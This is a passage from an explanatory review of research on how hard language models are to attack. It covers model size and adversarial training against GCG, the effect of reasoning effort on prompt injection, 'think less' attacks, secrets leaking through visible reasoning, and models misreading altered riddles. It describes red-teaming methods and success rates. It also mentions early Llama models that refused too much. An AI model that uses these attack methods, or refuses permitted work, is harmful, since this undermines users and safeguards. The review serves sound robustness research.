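Size helped more in the tests that changed the position of the added text. During training, this text always came at the end of the input. When the researchers inserted it 90% of the way through instead, large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. The size needed depended on the task. Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters kept its protection on the spam task but not on the harder task of judging harmlessness.

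When the added text came at the beginning, no model of any size was reliably protected. Jia and Liang's retrained reading system had failed in the same way when the distractor moved to the start. Howe and colleagues ran their test only once per model because it was expensive, but the failure occurred at every size. They suggest that still larger models might generalize to text at the beginning. It's also possible that these models had learned something too narrow, such as to ignore text near the end, and that varying the position during training would fix this.

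### Who gains more from extra computation?

Since computation helps both sides, Howe and colleagues asked how fast the attacker's spending has to grow to keep up with the defender's. They fixed the attack success rate at 2% and measured how much computation GCG needed per input to reach it after different amounts of adversarial training. Plotted on logarithmic scales, the results for each model form a roughly straight line, which corresponds to

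A = c × Dˢ

where A is the attacker's computation per input, D is the computation the defender has spent on adversarial training, and s is the slope of the line.

If the slope s is 1 and both sides double their spending, the success rate stays at 2%. If s is below 1 and the defender doubles their spending, the attacker can maintain that rate with less than double. For example, if s is 0.5 and the defender spends four times as much, the attacker needs to spend only twice as much to keep succeeding 2% of the time. An attacker who also spends four times as much succeeds more often than that.

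The slope was below 1 at every size tested, so the attacker had the advantage. It was even lower when the training had not covered that kind of attack.

This comparison shows how fast each side's compute grows, not which side uses more in total. The defender trains the model once, while the attacker needs more compute for every input. But the attacker may not need many successes. At a 2% success rate, someone who attacks 50 different inputs can expect to get about one through, which might be enough to get a dangerous request past a filter but is nearly useless to a spammer.

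With the same amount of compute used for adversarial training, a larger model takes more compute to attack. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model will eventually take more compute than defending it, even though for any one model, added compute still helps the attacker more than the defender.

### Will size eventually favor the defender?

There is little evidence that bigger models are harder to fool, though the hypothesis is reasonable. The main comparison tests Pythia models with up to 11.6 billion parameters on spam. The leading open models of 2025 had hundreds of billions, so applying the trend to them means extrapolating far beyond the sizes tested. Pythia is also an old family trained on relatively little text, and size made less difference in the newer Qwen2.5.

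The tasks are another limitation. Chatbots could be harder to attack than classifiers, because a jailbreak has to produce a whole reply that is both forbidden and useful, while an attacker can fool a spam filter by flipping one answer. But people can talk to a chatbot at length and reword their requests, and none of the three attacks did anything like that. We also can't tell from these attacks how well the training would work against a readable distractor, since a model could learn to ignore gibberish and still be misled by readable text.

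The balance between attacker and defender could also change if the defender's compute were counted differently. The current count includes adversarial training but not pre-training the bigger model. This is fair if a company was going to build the bigger model anyway, but not if it builds one to gain robustness.

The estimates of how much compute an attack needs assume that the attacker searches on the target model, which takes a lot of compute when the target is large. An attacker can instead search on a small model and reuse the resulting text on the large one. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, ran GCG on a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and then used the resulting text on Qwen3, a newer model with 8 billion. It produced harmful replies to 15% of the requests. Searching longer on the small model soon stopped helping, which limits the method, but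 up to that limit the size of the target adds almost nothing to the compute needed for the search.

Attackers currently have the advantage, but better defences could shift it to defenders. Howe and colleagues tested only adversarial training, and they note that GCG is a slow way to generate examples for it. Faster methods that alter a model's internal activity instead of its input might reduce the compute this training needs, and companies can add filters that check a model's inputs and outputs.

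### Size and safety training in chatbots

The idea that size helps mainly in combination with safety training goes back to *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). The researchers, at Anthropic, collected 38,961 attempts by people to get harmful output from models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. They tested four kinds of model at each size: a plain language model, one instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, one that generated several replies and kept the best, and one trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences. The last kind became harder to attack as it grew, but size made no clear difference for the other three.

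That evidence was early and covered only three model sizes, but it agrees well with what Howe and colleagues found. Bigger models seem to learn more from being taught how to respond to an attack, and size helps much less without that teaching.

More recently, Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked three sizes of Qwen2.5 that had gone through the same kind of safety training. They used 200 harmful requests and ran each attack for up to ten rounds. The attacks were GCG, one in which another language model rewrites the request after each failure, and one that wraps the request in ready-made templates. The researchers also attacked Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. A language model judged whether the replies were harmful.

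| Model | Parameters | GCG | Rewriting | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 81% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 73% | 97% | 94% |
| Tulu 3 after fine-tuning on ideal answers | 8 billion | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| Tulu 3 after further training on preferences | 8 billion | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| Tulu 3 after further training on checkable tasks | 8 billion | 54% | 79% | 90% |

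The percentages are shares of all requests, including any that a model would have answered without an attack. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 was somewhat better protected against GCG than the 0.5-billion version, but very little better against templates, which are far easier to use. Later training raised the success rate of templates against Tulu 3 from 50% to 90%, although the model's size did not change. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the later stages, which reward other qualities, weakened the model's tendency to refuse.

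They also measured how much computation an attacker needed to succeed on half of the requests. For GCG, it was 20 times higher on the largest Qwen2.5 model than on the smallest. Most of that increase comes from the extra computation in each step, since the largest model has 14 times as many parameters and takes roughly 14 times as much computation to run. For templates, the computation needed rose only 2.8 times.

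Training meant to improve safety can have mixed effects. A version of Qwen3 with extra safety training gave fewer harmful replies than the original model of the same size under the rewriting attack (75%, down from 98%), but more under GCG (67%, up from 36%). The extra training used attacks written in natural language, which GCG's strings don't resemble.

### Comparisons across companies

Many comparisons of size use models from different companies, which makes it hard to tell whether size caused the difference. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested seven models and found that larger ones tended to be more robust, with a correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success. With so few models, a correlation that strong could easily be chance (p = 0.12). The attacks succeeded 62.0% of the time against a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters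 and 18.4% of the time against a Llama model with 8 billion. These models are nearly the same size, so something else must account for most of the gap, and safety training is the obvious candidate.

In *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, Young (2025) tested ten models of 12 billion to 1 trillion parameters from eight companies. Young used another language model to attack each one over several turns of conversation, aiming to get harmful replies to 100 requests. The correlation between size and attack success was −0.12 (p = 0.74), and Young concludes that size doesn't predict robustness.

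Model size didn't predict much among these ten models, but the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, because with ten models a correlation has to reach about 0.65 in either direction to be statistically significant. Six of the models also gave in almost every time, so any effect of size would have been hard to see. The companies' safety training also differed at least as much as the models' sizes did.

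Young's study includes only one pair of models from the same company that differ in size, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models with 21 and 117 billion parameters. The attack succeeded on 78 requests against the smaller model and 73 against the larger, a difference that could well be due to chance. Both models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, 3.6 billion in the smaller and 5.1 billion in the larger, so they are close in size by that measure. Two other models in the study had the same number of parameters but very different results, because one reasoned at length before answering.

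### Bigger models also make better attackers

Size might affect robustness mainly through capability. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models try to jailbreak one another in more than 600 pairings. They first removed the safety training from the 22 open models used as attackers, so that these would not refuse the task. The targets were 29 models, including commercial ones. Each attack had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. The researchers tried four attack methods and kept the most successful result for each pairing.

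They measured ability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. More able attackers succeeded more often, and more able targets were harder to jailbreak. The best predictor was the gap between the two. With logit(x) standing for the natural logarithm of x ÷ (1 − x), their median curve is

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] − 0.79

On this curve, an attacker that scores 62% on the exam succeeds about 5% of the time against a target that scores 85%. If they swap roles, the success rate is about 80%. When the attacker and target are equally able, it is 31%.

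The main difficulty is again that safety training varies. Panfilov and colleagues gave every target the same safety instructions, but retraining them all the same way would have been too expensive. They left four early Llama models out of the fit because these were much more robust than their exam scores implied. At least one of the four had probably gone through adversarial training, and the others were known for refusing too much. Later Llama models were more capable and followed the same trend as other developers' models.

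Panfilov and colleagues predict that human red-teamers will succeed less and less as models overtake them. This assumes that people keep using methods like today's and work without help. The same results suggest that red-teamers could do better by having a capable model write the attacks, and each strong new open model gives them another one to try against systems already in use. The extrapolation by Howe and colleagues doesn't account for attackers that improve in this way, because it is based on fixed search programs that stay the same as models grow.

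## Does more time to reason make a model harder to fool?

More reasoning usually makes a model harder to fool when the rule it must follow is clear and the attacker sees only the final answer. It helps much less when the rule is open to interpretation, and it can make the model easier to fool when the attacker can read the reasoning.

The main evidence comes from tests that Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI published in January 2025. They varied how much reasoning effort they requested from o1-preview and o1-mini, two of the company's first reasoning models. They did not adversarially train the models on the tasks or give them any information about the attacks.

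Unlike adversarial training, extra reasoning doesn't require the developer to anticipate the attacks. It takes more computation for every answer, but the developer can save the longest reasoning for questions where a mistake would be serious.

### Arithmetic with a marked span

The arithmetic tests used addition, multiplication and competition mathematics problems. The attacker could write only inside the span that the model should ignore, and tried to make the model answer with 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. For the bakery's 47 + 38, these wrong answers would be 42, 86 and 595.

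Zaremba and colleagues used three main attacks:

- A many-shot attack fills the span with examples of the wrong behavior. It is static, and its strength is the number of tokens it takes up.
- In an adaptive attack, a second language model wrote the text, read a description of how the target had responded, and tried again, up to 25 times.
- A white-box attack put numbers straight into the model in place of words and tuned them using the model's parameters. Ordinary customers can't do this, so it gives a rough idea of the worst case.

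At any given strength, an attack's success rate tended towards zero as the model reasoned for longer, but longer or more persistent attacks raised it again. More reasoning helped even against the white-box attack on nearly all of the arithmetic tasks. However, an attacker who could insert enough of these tuned numbers, with no limit on their size, succeeded almost every time.

The results for the adaptive attack may make reasoning look slightly more protective than it is. The researchers plotted the attack's success against the total reasoning the target did during one attacker's run, and a run ended at the first success. A target that was fooled early therefore did little reasoning in total, however much it did for each reply. The many-shot results don't have this problem and show the same trend.

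In some tests the attack's success rate rose before it fell as the model reasoned more, most clearly when the attacker wanted seven times the correct answer. To answer 595, a model has to work out 85, spot the pattern in the attacker's text, and multiply. Zaremba and colleagues think that the attack fails when a model does very little reasoning because it can't complete these steps. With somewhat more reasoning the model can do what the attacker wants, and with more still it works out that the instruction is inside the span it should ignore. A low success rate at minimal effort can therefore mean that the model was unable to carry out the attacker's instruction.

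### Instructions planted in a web page

The web-page test is closer to ordinary use. Instructions planted in a page tell the model to output a fixed keyword instead of answering a factual question. The attacker could change the page only by adding more copies of the instructions. More copies made the attack more successful, but more reasoning reduced its success to zero in most settings. The same happened when the model read a series of search results and only the last one contained the attack.

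This result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. The keyword had nothing to do with the question, so a model that checked its answer against the request would notice something was wrong. An instruction that looks like part of the user's task is harder to spot.

### The human trial

Zaremba and colleagues also had 40 red-teamers try to make o1-preview break OpenAI's rules on erotic content, illicit behavior, extremism and self-harm. The model ran at five levels of reasoning effort, in random order, and the red-teamers didn't know which level they faced. The researchers rotated people between batches to vary the tactics.

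The red-teamers collected 20 successful prompts at each level, 100 in all. The researchers then tried each prompt at the other four levels, which made 80 transferred attacks per level.

| Reasoning effort | Lowest | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Transferred attacks that succeeded | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

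The red-teamers needed an average of 22.6 attempts per success at the highest level and 11.0 at the lowest, but the averages for the three levels in between were almost the same. Each average is based on only 20 successes. If every attempt at a given level had the same chance of working, the gap between the highest and lowest levels would be about two standard errors, so the trend is probably real but its size is very uncertain. Even the average at the highest level is not many attempts for a determined attacker.

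The drop from 36% to 19% probably overstates the benefit, because the two levels were tested with different prompts. Every prompt transferred to the lowest level had worked against the model at a higher one, while those transferred to the highest level had worked only at lower ones. Prompts that work against a harder target are likely to be stronger. Adversarial filtering causes the same kind of distortion when researchers compare models.

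### When the rule is unclear

Extra reasoning had mixed effects on requests for harmful information. In one test, Zaremba and colleagues combined 60 forbidden requests with 35 published jailbreaks and scored the worst tenth of the replies to each request. The scores improved almost steadily with more reasoning. But when they let a language model reword the requests freely, the attack succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning.

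The researchers blame the test more than the model. Much of the requested information has both harmless and harmful uses, and one of the first things the attacker tried was to remove any sign of bad intent. OpenAI's rules might allow the reworded request, but the automated grader still compared the reply with the original request and marked it as a failure. A similar problem arose when the researchers put the requests into the past tense. The many-shot attack then succeeded up to 25% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the original wording, and more reasoning didn't seem to help. But the researchers found it unclear whether many of the replies broke any rule.

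This explanation seems right about the model's reasoning, but it won't reassure anyone worried about the information itself. If a reply helps someone do harm, it matters little whether the request technically complied with the rules.

Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law more reliably with more time but can't fix a law that has loopholes. They say a safe response depends on four things: the model must be able to tell instructions from other text, suitable rules must exist, the model must know them, and it must apply them correctly to the case. Their results concern only the last. More reasoning did help on a set of OpenAI's own rules that they had chosen for being unambiguous.

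### Reasoning too little or too long

If reasoning protects a model, an attacker can try to make the model reason less. Zaremba and colleagues call this a "think less" attack. They combined a prompt that red-teamers had found with a many-shot attack of 64 examples. This made o1-mini reason much less and resist the attacker less often. The larger o1-preview was much more robust to this prompt, although a different one might work on it. Developers can watch for this attack, since unusually short reasoning is easy to detect.

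Most of the other attacks didn't work this way. The researchers checked how long the models reasoned under attack and usually found little change and sometimes an increase.

Requesting more effort helps on average, but unusually long reasoning on a particular input can be a sign that the model is more likely to be fooled. At all but the lowest effort level, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in cases of typical length. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that the model had got stuck in unproductive loops, and that an attacker could cause this on purpose. The extra reasoning may not have caused the failures, since a confusing attack could produce both.

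### When the attacker can read the reasoning

The o1 models keep their reasoning hidden, and OpenAI said little about how it controlled the length. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the work on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, including versions of DeepSeek R1, Qwen3 and Microsoft's Phi. They set reasoning budgets of 100 to 16,000 tokens. When a model reached its budget, they cut it off and asked for the final answer. If it stopped early, they prompted it to continue.

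Wu and colleagues first looked only at the final answers, in three tests:

- In a prompt-injection test, the models had to carry out a main instruction and ignore an unrelated one hidden in the data. One model, QwQ-32B, ignored the hidden instruction about 35% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% with 16,000.
- In a test of secrecy, users tried to extract a secret phrase from the model's instructions. QwQ-32B kept the secret about 60% of the time with the smallest budget and 80% with the largest.
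- In a test with harmful requests from 45 categories, the budget made little difference. Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters refused about 70% of them throughout.

This agrees well with the OpenAI results. The first two tests gave the model explicit rules, such as not to follow instructions in the data, while the third relied on the model's own judgement of what counts as harmful.

Wu and colleagues then counted a response as a failure if its reasoning contained the harmful or secret material, even when the final answer was fine. On this measure, more reasoning made the models less robust. For a version of DeepSeek R1 with 14 billion parameters, robustness to prompt injection fell from about 90% to below 20% as the reasoning budget grew from 100 tokens to 16,000. Its robustness on secrecy fell by roughly 60%. On harmful requests, the robustness of models fell by 20% to 40%.

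They explain this with a simple calculation. If each token of reasoning has at least a probability p of giving away something it shouldn't, then over L tokens

chance of at least one leak ≥ 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

With p at one in 10,000, the right-hand side is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The direction of the result is therefore almost inevitable, because adding to a text can't remove a secret it already contains. The experiment adds a measurement of the effect's size.

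Wu and colleagues point out that how much this matters depends on the attacker's goal. A secret is lost as soon as it appears anywhere the attacker can see it, and dangerous instructions are as useful in the reasoning as in the answer. But someone who plants an instruction usually wants to change the model's final output. A model that considers the instruction and then rejects it may count as a failure on this measure even though the attack didn't work. The steep fall on prompt injection is therefore the least worrying of the three.

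Hiding the reasoning removes only part of the risk. In a public competition, attackers got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their hidden reasoning at least 10 times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Models that use tools while they reason pose another risk, because those actions have consequences whatever the final answer is. Wu and colleagues simulated this by letting models write pretend tool calls in their reasoning. The share of attacks that one Phi model resisted fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning budget grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens. They call this result preliminary because the models couldn't actually use tools.

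### Does the benefit depend on training?

More reasoning may also help little if the model has misread the input. Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of o1 with vision on 200 photographs altered to fool Google's Bard chatbot, and extra reasoning lowered the attack success rate only from 46% to 39%.

*Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation called the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis, or RICH. It holds that extra computation helps more when the model's training data better reflects the components of the attacked input. A model has to make sense of an altered picture before it can obey a rule about it, and adversarial training gives the model practice with such pictures.

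One of their examples shows how this could work. They asked three image models to describe an altered photograph of an American coot, a black water bird, then gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet only the descriptions and asked it to name the subject. A model without adversarial training described a person swimming, and Claude answered "seashore" whether it reasoned briefly or at length. The model with the most adversarial training described a black bird, and Claude answered "redshank" with little reasoning and "American coot" with more.

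In their main experiment, McDonald and colleagues had a white-box attacker adjust the pixels of a picture until the model gave a particular wrong answer, for example that a football is a cube. The question could include a true statement about the object, with an instruction to trust the text over the picture. The researchers repeated the statement up to five times as a crude way of making the model do more computation. They then counted the steps the attacker needed, averaging over four pictures and three properties (color, shape and texture).

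| Model | Adversarial training | No statement | Statement once | Statement five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Extensive | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

Here the attacker could shift each pixel by up to a quarter of its range. When the limit was a sixteenth, which kept the pictures closer to the training data, the lightly trained model gained more, from 18.8 steps to 27.2. The attacker couldn't fool the extensively trained model at all within 100 steps.

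These numbers fit the hypothesis, but repeating a sentence is not the same as reasoning. Also, for the most robust model, about two thirds of the gain came from including the statement once, and only a third from repeating it.

A second experiment used actual reasoning. The same three models chose from 30 labels for each of the 200 photographs altered to fool Bard, either directly or after describing the picture. Describing it first raised accuracy from 38.0% to 44.5% for the model without adversarial training, from 56.0% to 65.5% with light training, and from 62.0% to 73.0% with extensive training. McDonald and colleagues report that only the last two gains are statistically significant at the strict threshold they chose, but the gains amount to 13, 19 and 22 photographs, and differences that small could easily be chance. The comparison with unaltered photographs is more persuasive. On those,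 the model without adversarial training gained 12.5 percentage points from describing the picture first, so the attack roughly halved the benefit of doing so. The two adversarially trained models gained at least as much on the altered photographs as on the unaltered ones.

Size didn't make up for a lack of adversarial training. A Llama model with 90 billion parameters and no such training went from 27.0% to 27.5% on a harder version of the task with 1,000 labels.

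McDonald and colleagues also tested InternVL 3.5, a reasoning model that accepts images. Thousands of tokens of reasoning helped it little on the altered photographs, but helped significantly after the researchers adversarially trained the component that processes images. On a picture of a weevil, the trained model mentioned the insect's long snout 28 times in its reasoning and identified the insect correctly. The original model mentioned a snout four times, wrote that there wasn't one, and got the answer wrong.

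Some training settings produced versions of the model with high accuracy on altered pictures from the start, but reduced accuracy on ordinary ones. These versions gained little from more reasoning. McDonald and colleagues suggest that the training had already achieved most of the possible gains. So a more robust model doesn't always gain more from reasoning, even if some initial robustness is necessary.

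All of these experiments used images. The hypothesis would also explain the results for text, since instructions planted in plain English, unlike altered pixels, look like ordinary training data. But nobody has tested it on text in the same way.

### Tests on newer models

Results from later tests range from a large benefit to none. The most favorable comes from *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026), which split each of 100 harmful requests across several passages so that no single passage stated it. The model had to piece the request together and then decide whether to refuse. The attacker had one attempt and didn't adapt it. When a request appeared whole, the 15 models gave safe replies 95% to 100% of the time on average, but they did much worse when they had to infer it.

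For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the share of safe replies to the scattered requests depended strongly on reasoning effort:

| Length of surrounding text | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 91% | 92% |
| 64,000 tokens | 12% | 40% | 63% |

Going from medium to high effort more than doubled the length of the reasoning but brought a smaller gain than going from low to medium. Fu and colleagues also read the reasoning of the smaller gpt-oss-20b at a length of 16,000 tokens. The model failed to recognize the harm in 72.7% of cases at low effort and 13.0% at high effort.

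This differs from the earlier finding that more reasoning does little against harmful requests, probably because the requests here clearly break the rules once the model has pieced them together. Noticing the harm takes reasoning, but there is less doubt about what the rule requires.

More reasoning did not protect a model against manipulative web design. *DECEPTICON* (2025) tested whether misleading page layouts could steer OpenAI's o3 during web tasks. The layouts succeeded 67.2% of the time at low reasoning effort, 68.0% at medium and 70.2% at high. These designs don't break a stated rule that the model could check, so reasoning for longer may not reveal anything wrong.

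More reasoning effort can make distractors more harmful. In *PerspectiveGap* (2026), models had to write instructions for other AI systems without including irrelevant material, none of which was designed as an attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 included such material in 7 of 30 scenarios (23.3%) at low effort and 12 of 30 (40.0%) at high effort.

The most recent test used a much stronger attacker. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write prompt injections by rewarding it whenever one worked. It trained first against weaker models and finally against OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra. They then tested it on 560 cases in which GPT-5.6-Terra was doing tasks such as shopping or managing code. With ten attempts per case, the attacker succeeded in 48.4% of cases when GPT-5.6-Terra used low reasoning effort, 45.0% at medium and 43.6% at high.

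Reasoning effort therefore made very little difference. With 560 cases, a gap of about five percentage points could be partly chance, although Yin and colleagues found the same overall direction on a second set of tasks. In the web-page test of January 2025, by contrast, the attack's success rate fell to zero. That test used different models and tasks, and a different attacker. Yin and colleagues' attacker had learned from its successes to present the planted task as part of what the user wanted. They used the same trained attacker at every effort level, so the small advantage they measured at high effort might shrink further if the attacker were adapted to it.

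## Why do models miss small changes to familiar questions?

In an old riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Sunday, spends one night there and leaves on Sunday. The usual explanation is that Sunday is the name of his horse. If the riddle is changed so that he leaves on Monday, there is nothing to explain, because Monday is the day after Sunday. But the question still looks like a riddle, so a model that knows the original may look for a trick. Changing one detail of a well-known question is enough to produce this kind of misleading query, so an attacker doesn't have to search for one.

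### Riddles with the trick removed

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 30 riddles from the internet and on altered versions of the same riddles, with a few words changed so that a literal answer was enough. Each model answered all 60 questions ten times, which gave 5,400 responses. The researchers asked each question in a separate conversation and requested one definite answer with a one-sentence explanation. Another model marked the answers, and its marks agreed closely with a person's on a sample of 240. The researchers also gave 100 people six questions each, three original and three altered.

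| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Treating the riddle as a trick question caused 90.8% of the models' wrong answers to altered riddles. The models gave inventive answers, such as a horse with an odd name, to 82.7% of the original riddles and 49.7% of the altered ones. The share of inventive answers fell much more for people, from 63.3% to 11.6%.

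Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept one answer per riddle, but they found that some other answers also made sense, so they added a more generous scoring. It accepts the horse as an answer to the altered cowboy riddle, for example, since a horse named Sunday can leave on a Monday. The models' scores still fell sharply under both the strict and the generous scoring. A few answers in the key are still debatable. The key gives December 25 as the end of Christmas, but some churches celebrate into January.

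The comparison between people and models is imperfect. The researchers excluded eight answers from people who already knew the riddle, but they couldn't do the same for models, so the scores on the original riddles don't show who is better at solving riddles. Each person also saw a mixture of original and altered questions and could have noticed that some had no trick, whereas the models saw one question at a time.

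Fascendini and colleagues argue that a model fails when it treats a riddle-like question as a trick without checking whether that particular question needs one. One could defend this behavior as a sensible bet, since questions worded like riddles nearly always have a trick, but they reply that this describes the same failure in kinder terms. Their reply seems right, because the detail that makes the trick unnecessary is in plain view, and people who read the same wording usually used it.

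### Do the models remember the riddles?

The researchers tested whether the models had memorized the original riddles by giving them the first 40% of each one and asking them to continue it word for word. They counted a riddle as recalled if the continuation was nearly identical to the real text.

| Model | Riddles recalled | Correct on originals | Correct on altered versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
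| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |

Models that recalled more riddles also solved more of the originals. The researchers then looked at individual riddles, adjusting for model ability and riddle difficulty. When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation higher, its odds of solving the original were 43% higher and its odds of solving the altered version were 24% lower. For a model with an otherwise even chance on both, that means about 59% on the original and 43% on the altered version.

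This is the best evidence in the study that recall causes errors, because the same memory helped with one version of a riddle and hurt with the other. If the errors came only from weaker models or harder riddles, the two scores should rise and fall together.

Memorization doesn't make the error inevitable, however. Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, but its score fell by only 10 percentage points, compared with 63 for Claude. After adjustment for differences between riddles, the gap is wider, with Gemini falling from 97.8% to 91.1% and Claude from 98.8% to 30.1%. The paper doesn't explain what Google did differently.

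A model can also make the error without having memorized the riddle verbatim. Qwen3.5 reproduced only one of the 30 riddles nearly word for word, but still got half of the altered ones wrong. It may have learned the answers without the exact wording, since it produced close paraphrases of many riddles. Or it may have learned a general tendency to treat questions as tricks. The study's results can't distinguish between these explanations, and Fascendini and colleagues say they haven't yet identified which features of a riddle trigger the error.

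The main limitation is that none of the models used extended reasoning. The researchers turned it off for Qwen3.5 because its long responses kept timing out, and they report that no other model used it either. The models also had little room to work through the question in their answers, because they were asked for a one-sentence explanation. More reasoning tends to help when the task is clear, so it would probably have raised the scores, but it's unclear from this study by how much.

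### Altered logic puzzles

An earlier study did include models that reason at length. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 well-known puzzles by hand, changing details so that the correct answer changed too. They say the 11 models they tested were nearly perfect on the original puzzles.

One of the puzzles also appears in the riddle study. In the original, a man must choose between deadly rooms, and the right choice is the one with lions that haven't eaten for three years, because they must be dead. In one variant, the lions have gone only three days without food and the fire in another room is in a fireplace, so that room is the intended answer. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all still chose the lions. Their answers included the false explanation that three days without food would leave the lions dead or too weak to attack. Mukhopadhyay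 and colleagues use the term "phantom recall" for cases where a model confidently repeats a solution or an explanation that no longer fits.

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, had the best score on the variants, 59.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 54.4% and GPT-4o scored 29.5%. GPT-4o solved only three variants that o3 didn't, while o3 solved 48 that GPT-4o didn't. These two models differ in more than reasoning, although the paper presents their results as a comparison of thinking with not thinking. The same comparison gave a lead of 10 percentage points for Google's models and 8 for Anthropic's, compared with 30 between o3 and GPT-4o.

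Some of the variants are also badly worded, which probably makes the models look worse than they are. In one, three ants on a triangle "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the question is how likely two of them are to collide. The intended answer is zero. The models answered 3/4, which is correct for the original puzzle, where each ant picks either direction at random. But one model wrote that it was interpreting the phrase as a random choice of direction, which is a reasonable reading of a contradictory sentence. In another variant, a dog crosses a river in the rain without getting its fur wet, and the answer is that the dog is bald. That is a trick answer, so it's reasonable for a model to look for a trick.

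### What goes wrong in the reasoning

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also examined 50 written solutions by five small open models. They treated each sentence as a step with a premise and a conclusion, and used GPT-4o to sort the steps into five types:

- In a sound step, a correct premise leads to a correct conclusion. Depending on the model, 46% to 51% of steps were of this type.
- In a deductive failure, the premise is correct but the conclusion is wrong.
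- In a compounded failure, both are wrong. Deductive and compounded failures together made up about 25% to 35% of steps.
- In a fortuitously correct step, a wrong premise happens to lead to a correct conclusion. Fewer than 6% of steps were like this.
- A declarative statement only repeats a clue or an earlier finding. These made up 17% to 19%.

Premises most often failed because they didn't contain enough evidence for the conclusion (24% to 27% of premise errors). The next most common problem was making assumptions the puzzle didn't support (21% to 23%), such as that three days without food kills a lion. Models also misstated the clues or carried an earlier mistake forward.

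These percentages are rough, because GPT-4o's labels matched people's only 71% of the time, while people agreed with one another about 91% of the time. The categories also don't record whether the model was repeating a memorized solution. An unsupported assumption or a misstated clue could come from a memorized solution or from an ordinary mistake. The claim that phantom recall dominates the errors therefore rests on reading the answers, without a direct test of memory like the one in the riddle study.

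Longer solutions weren't necessarily better. When Qwen2.5 was wrong, its solutions averaged 51 steps, compared with 5 for Llama. Qwen2.5 was still the most accurate of the five models, so length may reflect a model's style more than its chance of being right.

### Asking for structured thinking

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then wrote a prompt to reduce the errors. They instructed the model to read the puzzle twice and list what it was given, solve it step by step, and check the answer against the original question. They also told it to report any missing information and not to use memorized solutions, unstated assumptions or "standard" interpretations that the puzzle didn't mention.

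| Model | Usual prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 49.7% | 56.4% |
| Phi | 32.2% | 38.3% |
| Llama | 30.9% | 35.6% |
| InternLM | 26.8% | 36.9% |
| Mistral | 22.1% | 27.5% |

With the prompt, all five open models solved between 7 and 15 more of the 149 puzzles, but four of them still got most of the variants wrong. The researchers report a gain of about 10% for the commercial models. They developed the prompt by trying it on problems and adding rules to prevent the failures they saw. If those problems included the test puzzles, the prompt would help less with new ones.

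### Changed numbers in school mathematics

The best-known argument about altered questions concerns school mathematics. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2025) started from GSM8K, a popular test of more than 8,000 word problems that need only basic arithmetic. Those problems may have leaked into models' training data.

The researchers turned 100 of its problems into templates. In one problem, Sophie's nephew has 31 blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and a tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62. The tube therefore holds 62 − 31 − 8 − 9 = 14 balls. The template replaces Sophie, the nephew and the numbers with variables, and includes conditions that keep the problem solvable. Filling in each template 50 times gave 5,000 new problems, or 50 versions of the 100-question test.

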